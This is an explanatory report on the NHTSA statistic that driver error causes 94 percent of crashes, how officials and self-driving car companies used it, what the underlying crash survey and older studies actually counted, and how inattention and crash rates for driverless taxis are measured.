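# Driver error in road crashes and whether self-driving cars crash less than the average human driver

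## The two claims and the terms needed to judge them

A self-driving car uses computers to steer, brake and watch the road in place of a person. Companies already run such cars as taxis in several American cities, and the usual argument for them is safety. That argument contains two separate claims. The driver-error claim is that people's mistakes, such as looking at a phone, falling asleep or driving too fast, cause almost all road crashes; the usual figure is 94 percent. The crash-rate claim is that self-driving cars crash less often per mile than the average human driver.

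Investigators test the driver-error claim by reconstructing crashes. Testing the crash-rate claim requires counts of crashes and miles driven for both self-driving cars and human drivers.

The crash rate of the "average human driver" is all human crashes divided by all human miles, including those of people who should not have been driving. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US agency that regulates vehicle safety, attributed 11,904 deaths in 2024, 30 percent of the year's total, to crashes with a driver or motorcyclist over the alcohol threshold (*Overview of Motor Vehicle Traffic Crashes in 2024*, 2026). A self-driving car could therefore crash less than the average human driver and still crash more than a sober, rested one.

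### How the two claims came to be joined

Estimates that people cause nine in ten crashes are older than self-driving cars. *Human error as a cause of vehicle crashes*, by the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith, collects several: 90 to 93 percent in a 1979 American study, 95 percent in a 1980 British study, and 99 percent in a 2001 American study. The 94 percent figure comes from a 2015 NHTSA memo, which used a survey of crashes from 2005 to 2007 and counted the last failure before each crash, a narrower concept than the crash's cause.

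Mark Rosekind, then head of NHTSA, linked the two claims at a conference in San Francisco in July 2016. In the speech, published as NHTSA's *Remarks* (2016), he explained the agency's interest in automation by citing 35,200 road deaths in the previous year and saying that 94 percent of crashes could be traced to a human choice or error. With a way to account for all those choices, he said, the country could potentially prevent or mitigate "19 of every 20 crashes on the road," which he called the promise of automated vehicles. That estimate holds only if the technology removes every human lapse and introduces no failures of its own. Rosekind did not treat that as settled. Later in the speech he asked how safe is safe enough and answered that matching human drivers would not be enough, but he left open whether the target should be two, five or ten times safer, and whether to count crashes or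 deaths.

Officials later used the number without this caution and applied it to three different groups of crashes. In September 2016 the government published its first policy on automated vehicles, and the *Federal Register* notice, *Request for Comment on "Federal Automated Vehicles Policy"* (2016), said that 94 percent of crashes "can be tied to a human choice or behavior." In the press release for the same policy, the U.S. Department of Transportation's *U.S. DOT Issues Federal Policy for Safe Testing and Deployment* (2016), Rosekind said that human choice or error "caused" them. The next administration replaced the policy in 2017 but kept the argument. The new policy, the Department's *Automated Driving Systems 2.0*, called human error the major factor in 94 percent of all *fatal* crashes. NHTSA's website later gave the figure as 94 percent of *serious* crashes.

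Companies used the 94 percent figure in the same way. Waymo (2017), the driverless-taxi company that began as Google's self-driving car project, opened its safety report with 1.2 million road deaths a year worldwide and added that 94 percent of these crashes "involve human error," applying an American figure to the whole world. General Motors wrote that its self-driving vehicles aimed to eliminate driver error, "the primary cause of 94 percent of crashes." In the matching passage of its revised report, Waymo (2020) gave the worldwide death toll but omitted the percentage.

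The best-known objection came from Jennifer Homendy, chair of the National Transportation Safety Board, an independent federal body that investigates crashes. In January 2022 she told the Associated Press, in a story carried by Sentinel Colorado, that NHTSA's continued use of the statistic was "dangerous." The agency's website cited it in a section on the safety potential of automated vehicles, but Homendy's complaint was more about causation than automation. In Streetsblog's *'It Ain't 94 Percent'* (2022), she explained that her investigators look at the vehicle, the roadway and the regulators as well as the road user. She had also argued on Twitter, as Vice reported, that focusing only on drivers lets planners, engineers and carmakers avoid responsibility.

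### Why neither claim implies the other

Suppose human drivers have 100 crashes over a certain distance, and 94 of them would not have happened without a driver's error. Self-driving cars then cover the same distance and make none of those errors. If they cause no new crashes of their own, 6 crashes remain. If they cause 30 new crashes, the total is 36, still far below 100. If they cause 100, the total is 106, which is worse than the human drivers' record. The driver-error figure is 94 percent in all three cases, so knowing it isn't enough to determine which case is real.

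Failures that a self-driving car introduces may not be recorded as machine failures. *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos*, an article in the AI newsletter Understanding AI, describes a Waymo that stopped at the entrance to a freeway. Four vehicles got round it safely, but a Honda SUV trying to do the same hit a pickup truck in the next lane, and the truck broke through a railing and fell more than 15 feet. An investigator could fairly attribute that crash to human error, since a person was driving the SUV, but the SUV would not have had to go round the Waymo if the Waymo had kept moving. Hardware can also fail. *Very few of Waymo's most serious crashes were Waymo's fault*, from the same newsletter, includes a crash in which a wheel came off the Waymo. That article found that flaws in Waymo's software even arguably contributed to only a handful of the crashes it covered, so these cases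 show that self-driving cars add some failures, but not that such failures are common.

The crash-rate claim could also be true even if the 94 percent figure were badly wrong. Suppose driver lapses caused only 50 of the 100 crashes, and bad roads, weather and worn-out vehicles caused the rest. Self-driving cars that avoided 40 of those 50 and caused 5 new ones would have 65 crashes, about a third fewer than human drivers. Causes also overlap. A crash may require both a blind bend and a driver who takes it too fast, so either a straighter road or a slower driver would have prevented it. Homendy can therefore be right about shared blame without that counting against self-driving cars.

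The two claims are still loosely connected, because a high share of driver error shows that a better driver has room to reduce crashes. Smith similarly calls the figure a fine place to start a discussion of automation but the wrong place to end one, partly because automation "shifts some error from driver to designer."

The claim about crash rates has to be judged by crash counts, which are now available. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reported that Waymo's cars had 68 percent fewer crashes per mile than human drivers in the same places. Waymo itself reports 95 percent fewer crashes with serious injury or worse. How widely these figures apply depends on the data used to calculate them.

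### The scale of the problem

NHTSA estimates that 36,640 people died on US roads in 2025, 6.7 percent fewer than the 39,254 in 2024 (*Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate in 2025*, 2026). That is 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles, or one death for about every 91 million miles. It is the second-lowest rate on record, after 1.08 in 2014. The count includes only deaths within 30 days of the crash.

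The decline continued into 2026. NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department Reports Decline in Traffic Fatalities* (2026) estimated 16,750 deaths from January to June, down from 17,175 a year earlier, and a rate of 1.02, down from 1.05. The 1.02 isn't comparable to the full-year 1.10 because deaths per mile usually run higher in the second half of the year. In 2025 the rate was 1.05 in each of the first two quarters and 1.15 in each of the last two. NHTSA also revises recent totals as records come in. Its 2016 policy gave the 2015 toll as 35,092, and its current table has 35,484.

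Crashes of all kinds are far more common than deaths. NHTSA's latest count of police-reported crashes, for 2024, is 6,180,241:

| Worst outcome of the crash | Police-reported crashes, 2024 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Death | 36,297 | 0.6% |
| Injury | 1,676,700 | 27.1% |
| Property damage only | 4,467,244 | 72.3% |

About 2.42 million people were hurt. Nearly three-quarters of these crashes injured nobody, so a statement about "crashes" is mostly about property damage, and a fleet's record on crashes in general may differ from its record on deaths.

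WHO's *Road deaths fall by 21% globally but stronger action is needed* (2026) reports 1.16 million road deaths worldwide in 2025. The United States had about 3 percent of them, but most of the evidence on self-driving cars comes from there. More than half of the people killed worldwide were walking, cycling or riding a motorcycle.

### Terms, with an example of each

A *crash rate per mile* divides crashes by vehicle miles traveled (VMT), the total distance that a group of vehicles covers. It is usually given as incidents per million miles (IPMM). Suppose 100 cars drive 10,000 miles each, a million miles in all, and two of them collide with each other. That is one crash per million miles but two crashed vehicles per million miles. Companies report on their own vehicles, so a fair human figure must also count vehicles. Comparing a fleet's crashed-vehicle rate with the national crash rate would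 make human drivers look safer than they are.

A *police-reported crash* is one for which police filed a report. If a driver backs into a post and pays for the repair without telling police, the crash is missing from the national total. IIHS says that about half of all crashes and a third of injury crashes go unreported. Self-driving companies must report crashes to NHTSA under a 2021 federal order, and until an amendment took effect in 2025, they had to report even a car scraping its underside while turning into a parking lot. A raw comparison of the two sets of records would therefore count scrapes by self-driving cars that it would omit for human drivers.

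Police use the *injury severity scale* to classify the injuries of each person in a crash. NHTSA's *Overview of the 2024 Crash Investigation Sampling System* (2025) lists the upper classes as killed, incapacitating injury and non-incapacitating injury. NHTSA's *Nonmotorist Crashes in the 2024 Crash Investigation Sampling System* lists two classes below them, "possible injury" and "injured, severity unknown." The two passengers in the pickup truck that fell from the freeway complained of back pain and declined to go to hospital, so police would ordinarily record a possible injury for each. "Serious injury or worse" means incapacitating injury or death. The classification is an officer's judgment, usually made at the roadside, and not a medical diagnosis.

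The *automation levels* come from SAE International, an engineering standards body, and run from 0 to 5. The Congressional Research Service's *Safety Considerations for Automated Passenger Vehicles* (2026) and IIHS describe them as follows:

| Level | What the system does | What the human must do | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Warns, or brakes for a moment | Drive | Automatic emergency braking |
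| 1 | Steers or controls speed | Drive | Adaptive cruise control |
| 2 | Steers and controls speed | Watch the road at all times | Ford's BlueCruise |
| 3 | Drives in set conditions | Take over when asked | Traffic jam chauffeur |
| 4 | Drives in set conditions without supervision | Nothing | Waymo's taxis |
| 5 | Drives everywhere, in all conditions | Nothing | None exists |

The distinction between Level 2 and Level 4 matters most for the crash-rate claim. If a Level 2 system fails at speed, the driver has to notice and correct it at once. A Level 4 car has to bring itself to a safe stop without relying on anyone to step in. Level 2 therefore still depends on a human who may be tired or distracted, and gives that person a duller job. Waymo ran into this problem in 2012 with a Level 3 freeway system, when its own testers trusted the car too much and did not watch the road carefully enough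 to take over safely. The company cites this "handoff problem" as an important reason for pursuing full self-driving. A good record for Level 4 taxis is therefore not evidence about the driver assistance in private cars.

*Driverless operation* means Level 4 driving with no human driver in the vehicle. Companies also test Level 4 cars with a person at the wheel, who may prevent a crash that the software would have had. Of the 89 Waymo crashes that IIHS judged serious enough for a person to report to police, 64 happened in driverless operation and 25 under supervision. Only the 64 driverless crashes, divided by driverless miles, give the software's crash rate without human help. Waymo calls these miles "rider-only", even when the car is empty.

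A *95% confidence interval* is the range of true rates reasonably consistent with the number of crashes researchers observed. By chance, the same car on the same roads could have had somewhat more or fewer crashes. The 64 driverless crashes happened over about 50 million miles, a rate of 1.28 per million. As a rough rule, the interval extends about two square roots of the count to either side. The square root of 64 is 8, so the count could plausibly have been anything from 48 to 80, and the rate from 0.96 to 1.60. Sixteen crashes in 12.5 million miles would give the same rate but a wider interval, from 0.64 to 1.92. One of the IIHS results, a Waymo crash rate 4 percent above the human one in Austin, means little because the sample there was relatively small.

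### The order of steps

Researchers, companies and regulators have not agreed on a preferred way to assess the safety of automated vehicles, as the Congressional Research Service notes, so two honest studies can reach different percentages. A careful judge works in this order:

1. Find out what the 94 percent figure counts.
2. Estimate how many crashes inattention and fatigue actually contribute to.
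3. Work out how often human drivers crash per mile at each level of severity, allowing for the crashes that nobody reports.
4. Count the crashes and miles of self-driving cars, in driverless operation only.
5. Compare the two rates for the same kind of crash on the same kind of road, with confidence intervals.
6. Treat deaths separately, since they are rare enough to need far more miles.
7. Look at which crashes disappear and which remain, then ask whether the result holds for other companies, roads and cities.

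## Reading the statistic that driver error causes 94 percent of crashes

The 94 percent figure comes from the National Motor Vehicle Crash Causation Survey, which Congress authorized and NHTSA carried out from 2005 to 2007. The previous American study to investigate crash causes at the scene was nearly thirty years old and covered a single county in Indiana. NHTSA wanted national data on the moments before a crash, mainly to help engineers develop and evaluate crash-avoidance systems such as lane-departure warnings and electronic stability control.

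### Which crashes qualified

The rules appear in NHTSA's *National Motor Vehicle Crash Causation Survey* (2008), the agency's report to Congress. Investigators took a crash only if it met all of these conditions:

- It happened between 6 a.m. and midnight.
- It happened in traffic on a public road and caused injury or damage.
- A dispatcher had sent an ambulance.
- Police were still there when the investigator arrived, and so was at least one of the first three vehicles involved.
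- At least one of those three vehicles was a car, SUV, van or light truck with enough damage to need towing.
- Police completed a report.

Most crashes don't meet the survey's criteria. Its sample represents 2,189,000 crashes over two and a half years, or about 876,000 a year, while police reported 6.18 million crashes in 2024. The comparison is rough because the years differ, but the survey clearly left out many crashes. For example, it excludes a minor collision in a traffic queue after which both drivers drive home, and a crash in which a car knocks down a pedestrian but is only dented.

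The missing six hours matter because drunk and sleepy drivers are more common at night. The Indiana study, *Tri-Level Study of the Causes of Traffic Accidents* (Treat, Tumbas and colleagues, 1979), had the same problem at first. Until its crash-scene teams moved to round-the-clock coverage in February 1974, they worked only from late morning to 10:30 p.m. and saw too few night crashes and drunk drivers. Adding the night hours to the national survey would probably have raised the drivers' share slightly, so the gap does not explain why the figure is so high. However, the survey's count of sleeping drivers is probably too low.

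Officials have called the crashes in the survey "serious" or even "fatal." Although the crashes involved an ambulance and a tow truck, 48 percent of the drivers were uninjured and 0.8 percent died. The sample includes too few deaths to support a claim about fatal crashes.

### How investigators settled on one reason

NHTSA first chose areas across the country, then time slots and days within each area. During a chosen slot, an investigator listened to police and ambulance radio and drove to crashes until one met the conditions. NHTSA then weighted each crash in the sample according to its chance of selection, so a crash with a 1 in 400 chance stands for 400 crashes. The average weight is also about 400, since the 5,470 crashes in the sample represent about 2,189,000.

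Speed mattered because evidence disappears. Tow trucks remove vehicles, and people rethink what happened once they have left. At the scene, the investigators interviewed drivers, passengers and witnesses, photographed the vehicles and the road, and downloaded the cars' own data recorders where they could. They collected at least 600 items of information and coded the events leading up to each crash in four parts:

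1. The *movement* of the vehicle before anything went wrong, such as going straight.
2. The *critical event* that made the collision unavoidable, such as drifting over a lane line.
3. The *critical reason*, which is the immediate reason for the critical event and often the last failure in the chain.
4. The *associated factors*, meaning anything else present that could raise the risk, such as worn tires, a wet road or a tired driver.

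Investigators normally assigned one critical reason to one vehicle in each crash, so in a two-car crash at most one driver received it, whatever the other was doing. They could also list as many associated factors as they found, but they did not judge whether any of those had contributed to the crash.

One of the agency's own examples shows how investigators assigned the critical reason. The driver of an Isuzu pickup was overtaking a minivan in the rain when she felt the rear end slip. She lost control, hit a concrete barrier and then hit the minivan. The pickup's rear tires were nearly bald, with 1/32 of an inch of tread left. The investigator listed the tires as an associated factor and gave the critical reason as driving too fast for conditions, which counts as a driver's decision error.

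In the second case, a woman turned left at night across the path of an oncoming Honda, which she could not see properly because of headlight glare. The critical reason was again a decision error, misjudging the gap or the other car's speed. In the third, a driver went through a stop sign that overgrown branches had completely covered. The critical reason was attributed to the road, as a defective sign.

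Another investigator could reasonably have coded the first two differently, because glare and tires are both on the survey's list of possible critical reasons. NHTSA acknowledged that assigning a single reason to each crash "can be subjective in nature."

### The results and the agency's warning

The 2008 report did not print an overall percentage for drivers. A reader could work out 93 percent from the totals, as Smith did, and several NHTSA officials told him that they deliberately avoided speaking of causation in this context. The 94 percent appeared seven years later in a two-page memo, NHTSA's *Critical Reasons for Crashes Investigated in the National Motor Vehicle Crash Causation* (2015):

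| Critical reason assigned to | Estimated crashes | Share, with 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Drivers | 2,046,000 | 94% (±2.2) |
| Vehicles | 44,000 | 2% (±0.7) |
| Environment (road and weather) | 52,000 | 2% (±1.3) |
| Unknown | 47,000 | 2% (±1.4) |
| Total | 2,189,000 | 100% |

The memo divides the drivers' 2,046,000 crashes by type of error:

| Driver error | Estimated crashes | Share of driver crashes | Examples |
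|---|---|---|---|
| Recognition | 845,000 | 41% | Distraction; looking but not seeing |
| Decision | 684,000 | 33% | Too fast for a curve; misjudging a gap |
| Performance | 210,000 | 11% | Oversteering; poor control |
| Non-performance | 145,000 | 7% | Falling asleep; heart attack |
| Other | 162,000 | 8% | |

Drivers who fell asleep make up only part of the 7 percent, though people sometimes read it as their share alone. In the 2008 report's finer breakdown, sleep accounted for 3.2 percent of the driver crashes, and heart attacks and other physical impairments for 2.4 percent. The largest item, at 20 percent, was "inadequate surveillance," in which a driver failed to look, or looked but did not see.

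The confidence intervals account only for chance. A second investigator might have chosen a different reason for some crashes, so the true uncertainty is larger than 2.2 points.

The 2 percent for vehicles is also weak evidence, because investigators looked at the vehicles only from outside and so mostly found faults in visible parts such as tires and brakes. NHTSA cautions that the result may not represent faults inside the vehicle. Two residents of Maine nevertheless attached editions of the memo to testimony against the state's vehicle inspections, and one wrote that drivers caused 94 percent of accidents and mechanical failure only 2 percent. The survey cannot settle what share of crashes mechanical failure causes.

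The 2 percent for the environment is mostly ice, loose debris and glare. Investigators gave road design as the critical reason in 3 of the 5,471 crashes in the 2008 report, and signs or signals in 5. They listed road problems much more often as associated factors, recording at least one, usually a wet or slick surface, for 16 percent of the vehicles.

In the memo, NHTSA states that the critical reason is "not intended to be interpreted as the cause of the crash," nor as an assignment of fault. A revised edition, *Critical Reasons for Crashes Investigated in the National Motor Vehicle Crash Causation* (2018), repeats the warning and adds a section listing the hours covered and the other conditions. The 2015 edition had left out this information, including that the survey stopped at midnight.

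### What older studies counted

The older studies in Smith's list, which put the human share between 90 and 99 percent, each counted something different.

In the Indiana study, Treat and colleagues worked in Monroe County in the first half of the 1970s. Technicians went to 2,258 crashes, and a team that included a psychologist or sociologist, an automotive engineer and a reconstruction specialist examined 420 of them in depth. They defined a cause as a deficiency without which the accident would not have happened, and a crash could have any number of causes. The team also graded its confidence. "Certain" corresponded to about 95 percent confidence, and "probable" to about 80 percent. The in-depth results were:

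| Type of factor | Certain cause | Certain or probable |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 70.7% | 92.6% |
| Environment | 12.4% | 33.8% |
| Vehicle | 4.5% | 12.6% |

The second column includes some factors that only made the impact faster. The well-known 93 percent comes from this column, while the 90 percent often quoted with it comes from the technicians. The column adds up to 139 percent because many crashes had more than one kind of cause. At least 26 percent of crashes must have had both a human and an environmental factor, since the shares for those two kinds, 92.6 and 33.8 percent, add up to 126.4 percent.

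Environmental factors had a role in a third of the Indiana crashes but were the critical reason in only 2 percent of the national ones. The studies differ in place, period and type of crash, so the numbers are not strictly comparable. But much of the gap must come from the rules for assigning causes, because the Indiana team could name both the driver and a wet road for the same crash, while the national investigators normally had to choose one.

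Treat and colleagues cautioned that removing a factor would not necessarily remove the same percentage of accidents, citing experiments showing that people who know how an event turned out overestimate how predictable it was. They also called their standard for a deficiency "somewhat arbitrary." They compared drivers with an alert, sober person with good defensive habits, which is a demanding standard, and roads with one that had good visibility and a clear, dry surface, which is an easy one. They wrote that they would have listed many more vehicle causes if they had treated radar-actuated braking as normal equipment. Automatic emergency braking is now common on new cars, so a vehicle without it could today be listed as a cause of the same crash.

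The 1980 British study in Smith's list found that driver error, pedestrian error or impairment was the main contributory factor in 95 percent of crashes. That total would include crashes caused mainly by a pedestrian stepping into the road without looking, so the share for drivers alone must be smaller unless pedestrian error was never the main factor.

The highest figure, 99 percent, comes from *The Relative Frequency of Unsafe Driving Acts in Serious Traffic Crashes* (Hendricks, Freedman and colleagues, 2001). They studied 723 crashes at four American sites in 1996 and 1997, and judged that a driver's behavior "caused or contributed to" 717 of them. They did not weight the sample, which leaned toward severe crashes, so the result does not represent the country. The share is lower when counting drivers instead of crashes. Of the 1,284 drivers involved, 732, or 57 percent, had contributed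 in some way, and almost all of the others were in crashes attributed to another driver's behavior.

Hendricks and colleagues also give an example of how a contributing-factor method treats bald tires. When a car with bald tires loses control on a wet surface, the method lists the road, the driver's speed and the tires as contributing factors. The national survey coded the Isuzu pickup's crash, which was almost the same, as a driver's decision error.

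### Why nearly every crash passes the test

David Shinar, one of the Indiana researchers, later complained that people cite his study for the wrong reason. In conference remarks that Green reproduces in *Accident Statistics on Driver Error*, Shinar said the study identified behavior "that, had it been different, the accident would have been prevented," and never purported to identify the cause of the accidents. The published report does use the word "cause" throughout, but in the limited sense of something without which the crash would not have happened.

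Driver behavior almost always meets that test, because a driver controls a car's speed and direction until the last moment and could have done something differently in nearly any crash. A driver who slides on black ice could have gone slower, and one whose brakes fail could have had them checked. Even a driver who does nothing unusual could have left home later. The test therefore needs a standard for what a driver should have done, and the stricter the standard, the more crashes count as driver error.

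Green distinguishes crashes that a person could *possibly* avoid from crashes that a person would *likely* avoid. If a child runs out and only a driver who brakes within one second can stop in time, avoidance is possible, but many careful drivers would fail. Green believes that the 94 percent rests on the "possible" standard, because NHTSA counted drivers who had the last chance to avoid a crash. NHTSA's definition is slightly different, since it refers to the last *failure* in the chain of events, and the agency did not specify how quick or skillful a driver had to be. The survey contains no evidence for Green's suggestion that agencies inflate the number to win bigger budgets, but his distinction is still useful for reading any study that counts errors.

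The same test can also identify the road or the speed limit as a cause of the same crash. If a crash needs both a blind bend and a driver who takes it too fast, each is a cause in the same sense. Attributing crashes to one does not lower the share attributed to the other, so in principle both shares could be nearly 100 percent.

The critical reason is also usually the last failure before a crash. A road that has been too wide for forty years does not change in those final seconds, so it can hardly be the last failure. The covered stop sign counted because it was defective. If the town had never put up a sign at that junction, the investigator would probably have coded the same collision as a driver's failure to look.

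### One crash coded three ways

Suppose a man is driving at the 45 mph speed limit on a straight, wide road lined with shops. He looks down at a text message for two seconds. At that moment a woman coming the other way turns left across his lane, picking her own gap because the junction has no signal. Halfway through the turn she stops for a cyclist in the side street, and her car blocks his lane 250 feet ahead of him. He looks up, brakes, and hits the side of her car at about 40 mph.

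Assume that he needs 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes hard on dry pavement, at 0.7 times the acceleration of gravity. At 45 mph he covers 66 feet per second, so reacting takes 99 feet and braking another 97. The glance adds 132 feet. The same calculation at 30 mph gives:

| Speed | Stopping distance, eyes on the road | Stopping distance, two-second glance |
|---|---|---|
| 45 mph | 196 feet | 328 feet |
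| 30 mph | 109 feet | 197 feet |

He had 250 feet to stop. He would have stopped in time at 45 mph if he had not glanced at his phone, or at 30 mph even with the glance, with almost exactly the same distance to spare in each case. The phone and the speed therefore both pass Shinar's test. The missing signal passes too, because a green arrow for left turns would have held him at a red light while she crossed.

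| Way of coding | What the investigator records | Who could act on it |
|---|---|---|
| Critical reason | Driver: recognition error, internal distraction | The driver |
| Contributing factors | The glance; her decision to turn; the 45 mph speed; the missing signal | Both drivers and the road agency |
| Safe System | A road where a two-second lapse leads to a 40 mph side impact | Road agency, lawmakers, carmakers and drivers |

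An investigator assigning the critical reason might instead choose the woman's failure to see the cyclist before she turned. The crash would then be a different kind of recognition error, but it would still count toward the 94 percent. The list of contributing factors also depends on the standard for including them. Treat and colleagues might have left out the speed limit and the missing signal, because this road was dry and had good visibility.

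The Safe System approach assumes that people will make mistakes, and tries to design roads, vehicles and speed limits so that those mistakes do not kill anyone. An investigator who follows it would still record that the driver was using his phone, but would mainly ask why the road allowed fast traffic and unprotected left turns in the same place, and why his car did not brake by itself. The remedies might be a signal, a roundabout, a lower speed limit or automatic braking. A lower limit would help only if drivers kept to it, and on a road this wide many might not until the road was narrowed.

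The approach aims to reduce deaths rather than errors, and it does not produce a percentage to replace the 94 percent figure. Streetsblog USA's *The 94% Error* (2020) gives the example of a pickup driver who turns fast at a dark, badly marked crossing and kills a pedestrian. Better lighting, a tighter corner and a lower vehicle might save the pedestrian's life even if the driver's failure to yield were still the critical reason for the crash. Measures like these could reduce deaths a great deal while the share of crashes blamed on drivers stayed at 94 percent.

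### The dispute over the figure

State officials, like federal officials, left out NHTSA's warning. Streetsblog USA collected examples from several state transportation departments and the national association that represents them. Ohio's office for smart mobility wrote that once automated vehicles are on the road, human error "can then be omitted" from the crash equation. When Streetsblog USA asked about such statements, an Iowa official said his department was only generalizing from the study. Patrick McKenna, president of the national association, said he meant to stress everyone's part in preventing deaths, not to assign fault.

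Critics object mainly to what the number leads people to do. Leah Shahum of the Vision Zero Network, which campaigns to end traffic deaths, argued that it draws attention away from badly designed roads and dangerously high speed limits. Homendy, of the National Transportation Safety Board, told the Associated Press that a government cannot promote shared responsibility while it keeps publishing a 94 percent figure. TTNews carried the interview as *NTSB’s Homendy Calls DOT’s Serious Crash Stat Misleading*. She also told Streetsblog that people in the automated-vehicle industry used NHTSA's number to argue that their cars would simply fix the problem.

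NHTSA told the Associated Press that it would change the wording, and within days it removed the 94 percent figure from its materials. Days after that, the Department of Transportation published its National Roadway Safety Strategy, which adopted the Safe System approach and named zero as the only acceptable number of road deaths. NHTSA withdrew only its description of the survey's result, and the survey and its memo are unchanged.

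Homendy also said that the number was "not accurate," which is harder to accept without qualification than the rest of her case. The website was wrong to say that 94 percent of serious crashes are due to human error. But the survey estimated that investigators assigned the critical reason to drivers in 94 percent of qualifying crashes, and that is a fair summary of what they did. When Streetsblog asked her for the true percentage due to human error, she gave no figure and said that some of it is road users' decisions "but it ain't 94 percent." No single percentage could answer the question, because a crash can have several causes.

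Defenders of the figure can reply that drivers' behavior is still the most common immediate trigger of crashes, and several critics agree. In its article, Streetsblog USA accepts that human error plays a major role in the last critical reason, and Green thinks that drivers cause many and perhaps most accidents. A spokesman for Ohio's transportation department, which was beginning to question the statistic, said that engineering solutions are meaningless if drivers do not pay attention. The strongest evidence is from Indiana, where the in-depth team could also name the road or the vehicle as a cause and was still certain of a human cause in 71 percent of crashes.

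The share of crashes attributed to drivers is high partly because people do the driving. When a person makes every decision about speed and steering, the last wrong decision will nearly always be a person's. The finding is still informative, because sudden brake and tire failures, or careful drivers losing control on ice, could have been common causes of crashes, and in the survey neither was.

### What the 94 percent can support

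The statistic covers American crashes from 2005 to 2007 that happened between 6 a.m. and midnight and needed both an ambulance and a tow truck. In those crashes, investigators usually traced the last failure to a driver. This is good evidence that drivers' lapses matter and that anything that reliably prevents or corrects them could prevent many crashes. The evidence applies equally to drivers putting their phones away, automatic braking and self-driving taxis.

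The 94 percent figure does not show how many crashes better roads would prevent. The Indiana study's 34 percent for environmental factors is a closer estimate, although the study is old and local and used a lenient standard for roads. Nor is 94 percent an upper limit on the share of crashes that automation could prevent, because a self-driving car that slows down for ice might avoid some crashes that the survey assigned to the environment.

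The survey is also almost twenty years old. Electronic stability control, which NHTSA was still evaluating at the time, has since become compulsory on new American cars, so drivers who lose control now get help that most drivers in the survey did not have. Phones have changed even more, as most drivers did not yet carry a smartphone. In the survey, distraction inside the vehicle, including by passengers, radios and phones, was the critical reason in 11 percent of crashes attributed to drivers. The National Safety Council's *Undercounted is Underinvested* asks for new crash investigations of the same intensive kind, because some of today's communication and safety technologies did not exist at the time of the survey.

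## Estimating how much inattention and fatigue contribute

Failures to look, or to notice what was there, were the largest group of driver errors in the 2005–2007 crash survey. The survey could not show how many crashes would be prevented if drivers always paid attention, because it covered only crashes. That also requires knowing how often drivers are inattentive when nothing goes wrong, and how much inattention raises their risk of crashing. Most of what researchers know about this comes from filming people in their own cars.

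### How a glance becomes a crash

A lapse usually needs a second event before it turns into a crash. *Analysis of naturalistic driving study data* (Victor, Dozza and colleagues, 2014), a National Academies report, describes a woman who is about to merge on a freeway and looks over her shoulder for a gap. The car in front of her brakes while she is looking, and when she turns back it is too late to stop. If that car had kept its speed, the same glance would have been good driving. The report defines inattention as a mismatch between the attention a driver gives and the attention that safe driving demands at that moment, and distraction as turning attention to something that safe driving does not need, so the woman was inattentive but not distracted.

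In two seconds a car covers about 103 feet at 35 mph and about 191 feet at 65 mph. Suppose a driver at 65 mph is two seconds behind another car when it brakes as hard as it can. If both cars brake equally well, she has two seconds to start braking to avoid a collision. She needs 1.5 seconds to react, which leaves her half a second to spare.

Now suppose she looks away for two seconds. She will hit the car ahead if it starts braking during the first 1.5 seconds of her glance, but will just stop in time if it starts in the last half second. A one-second glance leads to a crash only if the braking starts in its first half second, so doubling the length of the glance triples the chance of a crash.

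If the car ahead brakes this hard once an hour, a randomly timed two-second glance still has only about a 1 in 2,400 chance of ending in a collision. A driver who took one such glance an hour would on average drive for 2,400 hours before colliding, which is several years of driving for most people. Drivers also choose when to look away. According to *Investigating speed-safety association*, one naturalistic driving study found that distractions were more common in clear weather and light traffic.

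Film of real drivers shows the same pattern. Victor and colleagues report that risk comes mainly from a single glance away from the road that overlaps a change ahead, and that it grows with the length of that glance. In *The Impact of Driver Inattention on Near-Crash/Crash Risk*, Klauer, Dingus and colleagues analyzed an earlier study and found that short glances to check the surroundings reduced the risk of a crash or near-crash. Glances away from the road that totaled more than two seconds, for any purpose, at least doubled it.

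### What police reports can capture

The official count of distraction comes from police reports. NHTSA's *Distracted Driving in 2024* (2026) found a distracted driver in 2,955 fatal crashes, 8 percent of the total, and in 12 percent of all police-reported crashes. The distraction-related crashes killed 3,208 people and injured about 315,000. Police recorded phone use in only 404 of the fatal crashes.

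These figures depend heavily on what drivers admit. A glance at a phone leaves no mark on the road, and NHTSA notes in its guide to safety countermeasures that drivers are often reluctant to admit they were distracted. Because some states' forms have a box for distraction and others leave officers to mention it in the written account, NHTSA also warns that some states may report too few cases and others too many.

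The official share also stayed at 8 percent of fatal crashes in every year from 2020 to 2024. Over the same period, the share of drivers whom trained observers saw handling a phone or other device rose from 2.8 to 4.5 percent, according to NHTSA's *Driver Electronic Device Use in 2024*. Other kinds of distraction may have declined, but the official share probably stayed flat because of limits on what police can find out.

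### What the cameras recorded

The 100-Car Naturalistic Driving Study, the first large study to film drivers, put cameras and sensors in 100 vehicles for more than a year. It covered about 2 million miles and 42,000 hours of driving by 241 people, according to FleetOwner's *Driver study finds distraction, fatigue big problems*. Virginia Tech (2006), whose transportation institute ran the study, found that drivers had been inattentive in some way during the three seconds before nearly 80 percent of the crashes and 65 percent of the near-crashes. The study counted drowsiness as inattention, along with phone use and other distractions.

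Like the 94 percent figure, the 80 percent figure has since been repeated inaccurately. The title of a 2006 summary of the study, *NHTSA: Driver Distraction a Factor in 80 Percent of Crashes*, changed inattention to distraction. *Investigating speed-safety association* likewise states that distracted driving contributes to about 80 percent of American accidents. The figure comes from 82 crashes, many of them slight because, according to NHTSA, the study counted any physical contact as a crash, including hitting a curb at more than 35 mph. It also includes no comparison with normal driving. If people were inattentive for 80 percent of their driving time, they would be inattentive before 80 percent of crashes even if inattention were harmless.

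A much larger study, part of the second Strategic Highway Research Program (SHRP 2), made that comparison possible. It filmed more than 3,500 drivers at six American sites between 2010 and 2013, over about 35 million miles. Tom Dingus of Virginia Tech and his colleagues published the main analysis in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2016. According to Virginia Tech's *Researchers determine driver risks using large-scale, crash-only naturalistic database* (2016), the team compared the seconds before each of 905 crashes with clips of "model driving," in which the driver was alert, attentive and sober. At least one driver-related factor (error, impairment, fatigue or distraction) was present in nearly 90 percent of the crashes. Drivers were doing something distracting more than half of the time they were driving.

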